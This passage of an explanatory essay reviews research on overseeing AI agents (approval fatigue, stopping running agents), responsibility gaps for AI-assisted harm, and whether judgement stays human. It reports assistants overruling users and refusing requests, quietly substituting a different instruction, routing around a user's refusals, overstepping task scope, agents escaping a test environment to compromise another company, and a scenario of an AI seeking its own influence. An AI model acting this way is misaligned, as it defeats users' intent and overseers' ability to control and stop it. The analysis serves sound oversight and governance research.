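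Few people will write a policy document before a weekend in Lisbon, and Baum and colleagues admit that their proposal takes time and attention. They also see a danger that organisations will produce agendas and inspection records that nobody reads, just to satisfy a regulator. Roles can remove some of the work of writing a policy because they supply many defaults. An employer's travel rules, for example, already cover much of what an employee's agent may book, so she needs to add only what is particular to her.

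An agent could also try to infer the wider purpose from what it remembers about its user, but this can fail in the opposite direction. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) collects public complaints about assistants that used earlier conversations as grounds for overruling a current request. One user asked for a last image prompt, and the assistant listed the day's previous "final" attempts, called the request procrastination and refused. Because Yang searched for such complaints, we can't use them to estimate how common the problem is.

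In an experiment with 360 participants, Yang compared assistants that openly resisted an instruction with assistants that quietly carried out a different one. When the assistant resisted openly, fewer people completed the task, but what they sent still matched the instruction. When the assistant instead supplied a letter that suspended an arrangement rather than cancelling it, 75 per cent of people sent it. Most of them may have come to prefer suspension, but 11 said afterwards that they had still wanted to cancel.

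The traveller needs to be able to change her goals as well as have them respected. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and counts the ability to reset goals as part of it. If she asks for the bus, keeping the taxi without telling her would be as bad as booking the bus without warning her that it will make her late. The agent should warn her and let her decide, since the conference may have moved her talk to the afternoon without the agent knowing.

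### How people answer permission requests

Every scheme so far depends on how the user answers when the agent asks for permission. Coding agents provide the best evidence of how users answer, because they routinely ask to run commands or change files. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use such agents and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

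Only 47.7 per cent of respondents said they read the approval requests carefully. About a third said that they skim them, a fifth that they approve by default, and a third that they have become less careful over time. One interviewee said that using an agent to save time makes little sense if "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

This is approval fatigue, and it makes a person's past approvals hard to interpret. Salerno and colleagues cite a report that users of Claude Code approve 93 per cent of its requests. Suppose 20 of 1,000 requests are harmful. A careful user who refuses 70 requests could catch all 20, while a user who refuses 70 at random would catch one or two. Both approve 93 per cent of requests, so an agent that stopped asking because of this rate might be relying on approvals from someone who no longer read the requests. Salerno and colleagues warn designers against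 treating repeated approval as a preference.

However, people approve some requests more readily than others. About three-quarters said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges, and almost all were more willing to grant read-only access. More than half would never let an agent see sensitive data or take full administrator rights. People seem to save their attention for requests that look dangerous, which is sensible if the danger is visible in the request.

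One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, and it changed others too. It stayed within its permissions but went beyond the task. Another interviewee refused several of an agent's requests, after which it stopped asking and carried on by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusals. A refusal can mean "don't do it this way" or "don't do it at all", and a "deny" button doesn't distinguish them. A traveller who refuses to let an agent use her credit card, for example, would hardly expect it to charge the hotel to her employer's account.

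These findings come from volunteers describing their own behaviour, and from people who work with software. Most travellers know less about how agents work, but a hotel booking may be easier for them to judge than an obscure command is for a programmer.

Setting rules in advance does not necessarily solve the problem. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved actions one at a time, some had a second AI model review them, and some wrote rules beforehand. The rules blocked less overreach than either of the other methods. For most of the rules, people had chosen "ask", which postponed the decision, and a person had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. This result counts against anticipatory oversight if people write their agendas in the same way. Baum and colleagues could reply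 that a single simulated day leaves no time to inspect the results and revise the rules, which their method depends on.

### Stopping an agent that is already running

If the user has approved something she shouldn't have, she can still try to stop the agent. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal analysis, argues that stopping a system depends on people and institutions as well as a switch, though lawmakers tend to think only of installing the switch. Perez describes a case from February 2026 in which a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his clothes caught in the steps. Passengers walked by for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, although anyone was allowed to use it and the danger was plain to see. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

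Perez breaks the ability to stop a system into four questions: what people can technically interrupt, who has the authority to do it, what evidence is enough to justify it, and whose knowledge counts in making that judgement. These are easy to answer for an escalator. They are harder for a chemical plant, which operators have to shut down in the right order, and for a railway, where stopping one train affects others. Agents present both of these difficulties and two more. Their work may be spread over several companies' computers, so that halting it in one place leaves it running in another, and a capable agent may find a way round the attempt to stop it.

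The booking agent raises all four questions on a small scale. Suppose the traveller presses stop after it has paid for the flight but before it has booked a room. Perez points out that rules such as the AI Act's, which call for a halt in a safe state, rarely define one. A flight without a room is arguably worse than a complete booking or none at all. The agent may also have handed the hotel search to a second agent, which keeps working after she presses stop. If her bank notices strange payments before she does, the bank needs the authority to act.

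Perez studied how often people stop harmful AI systems by having two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents under a protocol fixed in advance. Nobody stopped the system in about 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents that remained in the analysis. Where a stop would have been possible, people mostly lacked the legal or institutional power to intervene in cases of informational, economic and societal harm, and the technical means in cases involving physical harm or agents. These proportions are rough because they depend on which incidents people report and how well the models classified them. Perez also examined 40 laws and other governance documents from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements on stopping, and none fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what records to preserve, or when the system may run again.

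These problems became more pressing in 2026, when agents at leading AI companies went beyond what their operators had authorised. In July, as Perez recounts, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and compromised systems at another company, Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until four days later. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed embedded evaluators and coordinated checkpoints to pace the development of more capable AI, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day. Perez objects that such proposals leave open how to stop a system that is already running.

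Perez proposes a legal duty to keep agents stoppable at every point where someone could halt them, emergency powers over the infrastructure agents run on, and giving regulators and independent evaluators access to the evidence they need. Because stops will still sometimes fail, Perez also wants fallbacks that do not depend on AI.

### Four requirements for the booking agent

For someone who wants an agent to arrange a trip, these arguments and findings point to four requirements.

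1. *Bounded permissions.* The agent should have access only to what the trip requires, and only until the trip is booked. A payment card with a limit of £900 caps the loss even if the agent misreads the agenda, or a fraudulent website deceives it. The limits should apply to outcomes as well as to particular routes, so that refusing one card also rules out paying for the same room with another. They still can't guarantee that the agent does only what the traveller meant, since a bad hotel costs no more than a good one.

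2. *Reversible steps.* Where possible, the agent should hold a seat before it buys one and choose rooms with free or cheap cancellation. In the off-switch game, suppose the traveller can cancel an unsuitable package at a cost of 2 instead of losing 20. Booking at once is now worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 2 = 5.2, hardly less than the 6 from asking someone who never makes mistakes. Asking is better only if she judges correctly more than about 88 per cent of the time. The agent can therefore take many reversible steps without troubling her, provided that somebody notices the bad ones before the cancellation period ends.

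3. *Checkpoints at consequential choices.* The agent should save its questions for choices that are expensive, hard to undo or revealing, such as a non-refundable payment or a request for her passport details. Suppose one of the trip's 40 steps contains a serious mistake. If the agent asks about all 40, she is bored and has a 20 per cent chance of catching it. If it asks about only four, she pays attention and has an 80 per cent chance of catching it when it is among them. If the agent includes the right step nine times out of ten, her overall chance is 72 per cent. If it does so only one time in five, her chance drops to 16 per cent, and she would have been better off with all 40 questions. Since Feng and colleagues warn that agents may not reliably recognise consequential actions, she or the developer should name the most important ones in advance. The questions should also come early enough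 to be useful. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues that Salerno and colleagues describe, 48 participants preferred to confirm intermediate steps rather than only the finished result, when one early error may mean starting again.

4. *A working stop.* The stop should reach every process the agent has started, including work it has passed to other agents. It should then show the traveller what the agent has already paid for, what she can still cancel and by when. At least one way of stopping should lie outside the agent, so that her bank can block the card even if the software ignores her. The company that sells the agent should also test the stop on half-finished bookings, because that is when customers are most likely to press it.

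## Who is responsible when an assisted action does harm?

Suppose the diagnostic aid reports clear lungs, the doctor agrees and sends the patient home, and two days later he is in intensive care with pneumonia. If the aid is a tool, we can ask whether the doctor used it carelessly or the manufacturer made it badly, as we would with any faulty instrument. If the aid is an agent that reached its own decision, that decision seems to separate what the doctor and manufacturer did from the harm to the patient, and some philosophers conclude that nobody may be responsible.

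Who is responsible depends largely on the sense in which the system is an "agent". A thermostat acts, but nobody thinks this excuses the person who installed it. If a machine could deserve blame, we could simply blame it. Responsibility is hard to assign when a system is independent enough to seem to excuse its makers and users but cannot deserve blame itself.

### The argument for a gap

Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, reconstructs the argument for a responsibility gap roughly as follows:

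1. Somebody ought to be responsible for the harm.
2. Only a moral agent can be responsible, and the machine is not one.
3. A person can be responsible for an outcome only if she could control it and foresee it.
4. Because the machine acts partly on its own, no person could control or foresee what it did.

It follows that nobody is responsible when somebody ought to be. Andreas Matthias was the first to make this argument. According to *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, he thought we must either use learning machines and accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harms they cause, or do without their benefits.

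The argument looks weaker for advice than for delegated action, because the doctor herself sent the patient home. But she may have had no way to foresee this particular error, and the same may be true of the engineers.

Shared control raises a different difficulty. Wolkenstein and colleagues explain that brain–computer interfaces may create a responsibility gap because the user and the computer control an action together, making it hard to trace to either. If a brain-controlled wheelchair hits a passer-by, a record of both commands would help, but even if it showed that the software contributed 70 per cent of the turn, that wouldn't make the manufacturer 70 per cent responsible. The user may have steered at the passer-by on purpose, and the software may have been turning the wheelchair away from him.

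### Supervised machines

Nyholm (2017) argues in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* that automated systems do not act independently. He accepts that an automated car is an agent, since it pursues a goal and follows traffic rules. But a person chose the destination, and people can stop the car or change its software. He compares the car to a child who robs a bank with an adult. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult started the robbery and supervises it, so we hold the adult responsible.

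Unpredictability alone doesn't excuse anyone, in Nyholm's view. Someone who uses a dangerous device that she knows behaves randomly is responsible for the harm it does. To find the responsible people in a particular case, he would ask:

- Who supervises the machine?
- Who can start it, stop it or take over?
- Whose preferences does it follow?
- Who is best placed to watch what it does?
- Who understands, at least broadly, how it works?

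Nyholm would also consider who owns the machine and what role each person has. By these criteria, several parties could be responsible for what the diagnostic aid does. The doctor supervises it and can reject its findings, the manufacturer understands it better and can change it, and the hospital may have decided how cautious its reports should be. Nyholm admits that it is very difficult to determine who is *most* responsible in such cases and does not try to settle it. De Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, replies that worries about a gap are therefore still justified when several people are involved but are not obviously working together. The doctor and the engineers may never have spoken, and the tracing condition can fail for the same reason.

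Nyholm's account also depends on the person actually supervising. After a fatal crash in 2016, Tesla said its customer was "always in control and responsible". Nyholm thinks this is a sensible view of a driver who is supervising the car and would take over if necessary. But the Volvo experiment suggests that a driver may fail to take over even when she sees the danger. A doctor who has approved hundreds of correct reports in a row may be doing little actual supervising.

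### Instruments that can surprise their users

Köhler accepts that people supervise these machines but denies that the two collaborate. On the philosopher Michael Bratman's account, two people go for a walk together only if each intends that the two of them walk, their plans fit together, and both know all this. An automated car can do its job without this shared intention. It needs only the goal of reaching an address, while its passenger intends to use it to get home.

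Köhler thinks the ordinary rules for using instruments apply even when the instrument is an agent. We already have such rules for animals. Someone who trains and sells police dogs must train them well, make sure that handlers can control them, and warn buyers of the risks. A handler must use the dog only for suitable tasks and keep it away from bystanders. A trainer or handler who neglects these duties is responsible if the dog bites someone as a result. Since people have far more control over AI than over dogs, Köhler expects stricter duties for its designers and users.

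He answers the point about foresight by distinguishing two situations. If nobody can predict what a machine will do, using it where it could seriously hurt someone is reckless. If its designers have made it reliable but can't rule out every failure, responsibility depends on how large the risk was and whether everyone took proper care. When the risk was low and everyone was careful, the harm is an accident, and insisting that somebody ought to be responsible is a mistake.

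The diagnostic aid is a bit like a sniffer dog, which gives a signal and leaves an officer to decide whether to search. An officer who knows that her dog also signals at food should take that into account. Similarly, a doctor is responsible if the pneumonia was plain to see on the X-ray and she never looked at it. If the manufacturer knew that the aid missed pneumonia on certain scanners and didn't warn the hospital, the manufacturer is responsible. If no competent doctor could have seen the pneumonia and the manufacturer had tested the aid thoroughly, the harm was an accident.

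These results seem right. The harder case is a doctor who has 30 seconds for each scan and an aid that has been correct for months. Many rules for instruments assume that a careful user will notice when something goes wrong, but experiments on automation bias suggest that careful users often don't. Köhler can reply that the hospital breached its duty by giving the doctor so little time. But then his account depends mostly on what duties we decide hospitals should have, which we can't work out by calling the aid an instrument.

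### A gap in control

Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, also deny that there are responsibility gaps. They argue that some harms are blameless, and that we can indirectly blame designers, manufacturers or regulators for the rest. They think the real problem is a "control gap", which exists when a machine does not respond to reasons well enough to keep its risks morally acceptable.

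Suppose we decide that a diagnostic aid should miss no more than 5 in 100 cases of pneumonia, and this one misses 12. The control gap exists from the first day, before the aid has harmed anyone. The people who built or approved the aid are then mainly to blame for our patient's illness, though the doctor shares the blame if she knew about the problem or ignored something obvious. If the aid misses only 4 in 100, our patient may simply have been unlucky.

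This view has the advantage of encouraging people to look for the problem in advance. Its weakness is that somebody has to decide that 5 misses are acceptable, and a manufacturer may well choose a different number than a patient would. For an aid that only advises, the standard should also apply to the doctor and the aid together, since the doctor's review affects how many cases they miss.

A few philosophers would rather accept some responsibility gaps. In *Tragic Choices*, John Danaher argues that these gaps can be welcome when every option is bad and choosing would be a heavy burden. A doctor who has to give a donor organ to one of two patients might be relieved to leave the decision to a machine. But the patient who doesn't get the organ may still want a person to explain why.

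### Blaming the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes the opposite mistake, which is to blame the nearest human for the failure of a system that person had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

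One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to think it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators.

A responsibility gap, where there is nobody we can fairly blame, can lead to a moral crumple zone, where we blame the wrong person. Nyholm describes Danaher's idea of a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for a harm but no one is an appropriate target. If people want a culprit badly enough, they may blame the doctor whose name is on the report because she is easy to find. A hospital creates a crumple zone if it appoints her as overseer so that somebody is responsible, but doesn't give her time to look at the scans.

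There is some evidence that people mainly blame the human operator even when they understand the automation's part in the harm. Participants in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* did so, although they recognised that the automation had made it harder for the driver to avoid the crash.

### Whom do people blame?

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) tested how these judgements change as an AI system decides more for itself. They gave British and American participants a fictional report about an AI system that hacked hundreds of bank accounts after a conversation with a user. In one version, the user told it to break into the accounts. In another, the user only asked it to "generate money quickly" and it chose the method. In a third, the user only mentioned needing money for a political campaign,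 and the AI decided to acquire money to increase its own influence.

A later experiment added a developer to the first two versions. The developer had either released the AI despite a worrying test result or failed to test it properly. Each experiment in the table had about 160 participants, who rated everyone involved from 0 to 100. The ratings were separate, so they don't have to add up to 100.

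| What the AI chose | Developer's fault | Causality: user / AI / developer | Blame: user / AI / developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither goal nor method | Not mentioned | 82 / 62 / – | 87 / 47 / – |
| Method only | Not mentioned | 51 / 80 / – | 50 / 74 / – |
| Goal and method | Not mentioned | 48 / 78 / – | 49 / 73 / – |
| Neither goal nor method | Ignored a test result | 86 / 54 / 78 | 88 / 49 / 78 |
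| Method only | Tested too little | 38 / 73 / 82 | 36 / 68 / 82 |

People blamed the user much more than the AI when the AI carried out the user's plan, but they blamed the AI more than the user when it chose the method. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made no significant difference. So the important change seems to come fairly early, when the AI starts making the plan itself.

When the AI chose the method, participants blamed the user less if the story included a careless developer (36 compared with 50), although this version also had him go shopping and leave the AI unsupervised. Their ratings of the AI hardly changed. They blamed the developer most, ahead of the AI that had done the hacking. But the developer was at fault in both versions, so the experiment doesn't show how people would judge a developer who had taken every reasonable precaution, which is the case the argument for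 a gap depends on.

Another experiment, also with 160 participants, reversed the roles, with the AI giving the instruction and Brown doing the hacking. This is closer to the doctor's situation, because a person acts on a machine's output. Brown's blame rating was 87 and the AI's was 57, even though the AI had named the bank and told him to break in. When it told him only to make money quickly, the ratings were 94 and 26. The doctor might also take most of the blame for following bad advice, although Brown knew he was committing a crime, while she thought she was helping her patient.

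Carro and Lagnado think their results count against the responsibility gap, because participants still held humans responsible even when the AI played the leading part. But the argument for a gap is about whom we can *fairly* blame, and people may blame someone unfairly. Participants also gave the AI a blame rating of about 70 whenever it chose the method, although most philosophers in this debate think an AI can't be responsible at all. This mismatch looks more like evidence for Danaher's retribution gap. The study's wording, that the AI "took the initiative" and decided "autonomously", may have encouraged the high ratings.

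### A crash in Key Largo

Courts have to decide who pays for harm even if philosophers don't agree on who is to blame. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. According to Claims Journal (2026), he bent down to look for his phone, drove through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV while its two occupants were standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

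Tesla blamed the driver. Its manual contained apparently unambiguous warnings, but Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Autopilot Suit Over Fatal Florida Crash Goes to Trial* (2025) reports that the plaintiffs considered them inadequate, partly because they were hard to access. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment*, the judge's pretrial opinion also mentioned a 2016 Tesla video, which stated that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons".

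In August 2025, the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that the jury thought Autopilot's design and rollout had helped make the driver, McGee, inattentive. It puts Tesla's share of the compensation at $42.6 million, which implies total losses of about $129 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

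The verdict is not final. Judge Beth Bloom refused to set it aside in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports that in November Tesla was still asking the appeal court to overturn the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness caused the crash, not a defect. Business groups supporting Tesla argue, in a brief described in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), that product liability should not include a duty to adopt non-standard safety features.

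The verdict fits Köhler's view best. The jury treated the car as an instrument and divided responsibility between a careless user and a manufacturer that had made carelessness more likely. Nyholm's questions could lead to the same division, unless we assume, as Tesla did in 2016, that only the supervising driver is responsible. The jury also avoided making McGee a moral crumple zone, though he was at fault for choosing to look for his phone.

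### Paying without blaming

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products sold or put into service after 9 December 2026, and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The manufacturer is also liable for defects that arise after the sale from things it still controls, such as software updates.

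These rules help the patient when the evidence is inside a system he can't examine. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the technology is so complex that the patient still faces excessive difficulty proving his case, the court can presume a defect or a causal link once he has shown that one is likely.

Suppose the aid was defective, the doctor was also negligent, and the patient's losses come to €90,000. If a court divided compensation by fault, as in *Benavides*, a manufacturer that was one-third responsible would pay €30,000, and the patient would have to get the rest from the doctor or her hospital. Under the directive, the patient can claim the full €90,000 from the manufacturer, which may then try to recover part of it from the doctor or hospital. He therefore has less reason to sue the doctor, but he still can under national negligence law, where the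 test is generally whether she was as careful as a competent doctor should be.

The directive comes closest to Hindriks and Veluwenkamp's position, because liability under it depends on whether the product was safe enough, and a manufacturer may have to pay even if nobody deserves blame. The victim still bears the loss in some cases. If the aid was as safe as people were entitled to expect, the patient has no claim under the directive, and in most countries a manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

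The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses. A traveller whose AI booking agent pays for the wrong hotel would therefore have to rely on her contract with the company that sold her the agent.

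## Does judgement stay human when machines calculate better?

A court can decide who pays when a diagnostic aid misses pneumonia, but it can't decide what a doctor should still do herself once the aid reads X-rays better than she does. A common answer is that she will leave the calculation to the machine and make the judgements herself. Whether that division of labour can last depends on what judgement is, and its defenders define judgement in quite different ways.

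### Deciding and choosing

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, came to the question through ELIZA, a program he wrote in the 1960s. It imitated a psychotherapist by looking for keywords in what people typed and turning their sentences into questions. If someone complained about "everybody", it might ask who in particular they were thinking of. According to *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023), Weizenbaum was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with the program.

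Joseph Weizenbaum's 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, separates deciding from choosing. Just Tech's short summary of the book describes deciding as a computational activity that someone could eventually program. Choosing comes from judgement, which can take in non-mathematical factors such as emotions. On this view, a program might decide which of two drugs is more likely to shrink a tumour, while the patient chooses whether to spend the summer in treatment.

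In *A Response to John McCarthy* (Weizenbaum, 1976), a reply to a critical review by one of the founders of AI research, Weizenbaum repeated that he saw no way to put a limit on a computer's intelligence. But he expected that intelligence to remain alien to some human affairs, because a computer does not grow up among people. He accepted that computers might even reach correct decisions in law or psychiatry, but objected that they would do so "on bases no human being should be willing to accept" (quoted in *Judging Computation*, Berry, 2024).

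McCarthy could not see what was wrong with psychotherapy by machine if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and that we have to ask what patients lose by it. He feared that patients who confided in a machine would come to see themselves as mere objects. In 1972 he had made the more practical objection, which Berry also quotes, that if no human is responsible for "what the machine says", nobody has a basis for challenging it.

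Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, replied that Weizenbaum had confused being an outsider with being incompetent. A doctor from abroad may treat an illness better than anyone in the place she visits, and a computer may be good at choosing treatments for infections even though it cannot catch them. Moor argued that we can find out how well a computer decides only by testing it. We can count its successes where standards are clear, as in picking winning horses, but we also have to examine its reasons where standards are fuzzy, as in grading students. His example was MYCIN, a program that used more than 200 rules to recommend drugs for bacterial infections and could explain how it reached its advice. In an early evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75 per cent of cases.

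Moor still thought computers should never decide what our basic goals and values are, or which of them take priority, because we have no further goals against which to check such a decision. He thought this would restrict computers very little, since people rarely change their basic goals.

Weizenbaum's limit may be less absolute than it sounds. He wrote that because we have no way *now* of making computers wise, we ought not *now* to give them tasks that demand wisdom. That leaves open what we should do if somebody finds a way. But his fear about how patients would see themselves might apply even to a wise machine.

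### Reckoning and judgement

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith made a similar distinction in his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. In the abstract of *Reckoning and Judgment*, a talk on the same theme, he uses "reckoning" for the calculative rationality at which computers excel. He describes judgement as "dispassionate, deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action", and says it must suit the situation. He argued that AI would produce reckoning systems that change the world, but that nothing in AI as then conceived came close to judgement.

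The diagnostic aid that responded to a printed letter on the X-ray is a good example of reckoning, because it could not recognise that pneumonia in every outpatient was absurd. A doctor might well notice, because she knows the image represents somebody's lungs and cares whether it matches them. Smith thought a system capable of judgement must be able to tell the world from its own representation of it, and care about the difference. He therefore uses "dispassionate" in his definition to mean fair and open-minded rather than indifferent.

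In *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, a tribute written after Smith's death, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks his verdict on AI is still true. She quotes his complaint that nothing matters to computational systems: "They don't give a damn." She also recalls two of his fears: that people would rely on reckoning where a situation calls for judgement, and that they would be so impressed by reckoning that they came to expect less than judgement from each other.

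Smith's standard is demanding, and many people fail it on an ordinary working day. A doctor who accepts the hundredth report without looking at the X-ray is not deliberating. Smith can reply that people should aspire to judgement, and that we can criticise this doctor only because we know she could do better. That seems right, but it doesn't help us decide who should read the X-rays. For the patient, the relevant comparison is between the aid and the doctor as she actually works.

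Commitment also seems hard to test for in a machine. A language model can write that it cares about the patient, but Smith would presumably call this more reckoning. If no behaviour would persuade him that a machine is committed, good results can't refute his view, but we can't use them to identify which tasks need commitment either.

### Putting a value on outcomes

Economists have proposed a narrower definition of judgement that is much easier to apply. Digitopoly's *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence* (2016) divides a visit to the doctor into five components. The data are the X-rays and blood tests. The prediction is what would happen under treatment A or treatment B. Judgement is weighing these options in light of the patient's age, lifestyle and family. The action and its outcome follow. Machines make prediction cheaper, which lowers the value of human skill at predicting.

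*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) defines judgement as working out the payoff of each action in each situation that might arise. Suppose a bank has to approve or refuse a card payment. The decision is easy if the bank knows whether the payment is honest. Otherwise, it has to know how bad it is to turn away an honest customer compared with paying a thief, and an estimate of the probability of fraud can't supply that.

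Medicine has had a formula for such decisions since 1975, when Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published one. Let *p* be the probability that a patient has a disease, *b* the benefit of treating someone who has it, and *c* the harm of treating someone who doesn't. Treatment is worthwhile on average if

*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *c*,

which is the same as

*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*).

Suppose the aid reports a 10 per cent probability of disease. If *b* is 19 and *c* is 1, the threshold is 1/20, or 5 per cent, so the doctor should treat, with an expected gain of 0.1 × 19 − 0.9 × 1 = 1. If *b* is only 4, perhaps because the disease is usually mild, the threshold is 1/5, or 20 per cent. Treatment then has an expected result of 0.1 × 4 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.5, so she should not treat. Two doctors could accept the same 10 per cent estimate and still disagree about treatment because they assign different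 values to *b*, and a more accurate aid that also reported 10 per cent would not resolve their disagreement.

But a better aid would produce fewer reports of 10 per cent. If it could tell almost perfectly who is sick, most of its reports would be close to 0 or 100 per cent, and both doctors would make the same decisions. So better prediction settles some cases that used to call for judgement.

Better machine prediction also changes which kind of judgement is useful. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, show this with a model in which a decision may have hidden benefits or hidden costs. Suppose an operation is worth 12 to a patient if her tumour responds and nothing if it doesn't, with even odds, while leaving the tumour alone is worth 8. The operation is worth only 6 on average, so her doctor advises against it. A hidden cost of operating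 would not change this advice, but a hidden benefit might. If the doctor learns that a successful operation would also let the patient sing again, which is worth another 6 to her, the average rises to 9, more than the value of leaving the tumour alone.

Now suppose a reliable test shows that the tumour will respond. The operation is worth 12, and the doctor will recommend it whether or not she discovers the extra benefit. Only a hidden harm could change her advice. If the operation would damage the patient's voice, that lowers its value by 6, making it worth less than leaving the tumour alone. So as prediction improves, people become less useful for spotting reasons to take a risk and more useful for spotting reasons to hold back.

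The same model partly defends the doctor who doesn't look at every scan. Suppose each of ten patients has a problem that the aid can't see, and catching it would be worth 10 for each of five patients and 2 for each of the others. If the doctor reviews all ten cases, she is hurried and catches one in five problems, which is worth 0.2 × 60 = 12. If she reviews only the five serious cases, she catches half, which is worth 0.5 × 50 = 25. The aid then has what Agrawal and colleagues call real authority over the other five cases, even though she would have improved those decisions by looking. This defence holds only if she chose which cases to skip and had good reasons.

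The definition also leaves open whose judgement counts. Agrawal and colleagues imagine a report that a mass in a patient's liver has a 66.6 per cent chance of being benign, 33.3 per cent of being malignant and 0.1 per cent of not being real. Somebody has to decide what a biopsy would be worth in each case, and the researchers doubt that this must be the radiologist. Much of the benefit and harm falls on the patient, so she is often the obvious person to ask.

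The formula also casts doubt on Moor's claim that his prohibition would restrict computers very little. Almost everyone wants to live longer and to avoid needless suffering, but choosing a treatment threshold of 5 per cent rather than 20 per cent sets a different priority between these goals. If computers may never set priorities among basic values, they must not choose treatment thresholds, which are common in medicine.

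### Could a machine learn the values?

The economists' boundary depends on an assumption about technology. Their 2018 paper calls judgement uniquely human "at the moment", and the 2019 chapter assumes that an AI system can work out people's values only through some simple experiments. Yet *Prediction Machines* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018), their book for a general audience, has a chapter called "Predicting Judgment". It opens with Waymo's self-driving cars, which had to learn to brake smoothly because passengers dislike sudden stops.

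A machine could try to learn *b* and *c* by watching doctors. If a doctor treats patients whose probability of disease is 8 per cent but not those at 4 per cent, her threshold lies between the two, so she must value the benefit at between 11.5 and 24 times the harm. With more cases the machine could narrow this range, and the formula needs only the ratio of benefit to harm.

The calculation assumes that the doctor believes the same probabilities as the machine. Suppose she treats a patient whose true risk is 10 per cent. She may think the benefit is 19 times the harm, or she may think it is only 4 times the harm and wrongly believe that the risk is 30 per cent. Both explanations fit what she did, but if the second is true, a machine that copies the values in the first will treat many patients she would want to leave alone. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that, in general,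 we cannot separate a person's preferences from her mistakes by observing her behaviour, unless we make further assumptions.

Averaging patients' thresholds can also lead to wrong decisions. If half of a hospital's patients have a threshold of 5 per cent and half have one of 20 per cent, the average is 12.5 per cent. A machine that used the average would leave everyone with a 10 per cent risk untreated, which is wrong for the half whose threshold is 5 per cent.

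A language model can explain the options to each patient, ask what she thinks of them and record her answers, and it may have more time for this than her doctor does. But some patients have no settled values until they have talked the matter over, and how the question is asked may influence the answer. A patient can also change her mind the next morning, and the model's estimate of her preferences is then out of date, however accurate it was before.

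So a machine could probably learn people's values well enough for many routine decisions, much as it can learn how they like a car to brake. Under the economists' definition, judgement is what a prediction lacks, but that is no reason to think only a human could ever supply it.

### What has to be true for judgement to stay human?

The statement that judgement will stay human can mean at least three things:

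- Machines cannot produce good judgements.
- Machines can produce good judgements, but they do not really judge.
- Machines may be able to judge, but they should not have the final say.

Weizenbaum mostly defended the last of these, and Smith the second. Recent experiments mainly test whether machines can produce good judgements at all, and the sceptics' position on that question has weakened.

Mathematics provides the clearest results, because a proof is either valid or not. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and newer systems now work on open research problems. Smith would call this reckoning, which he never doubted machines could do.

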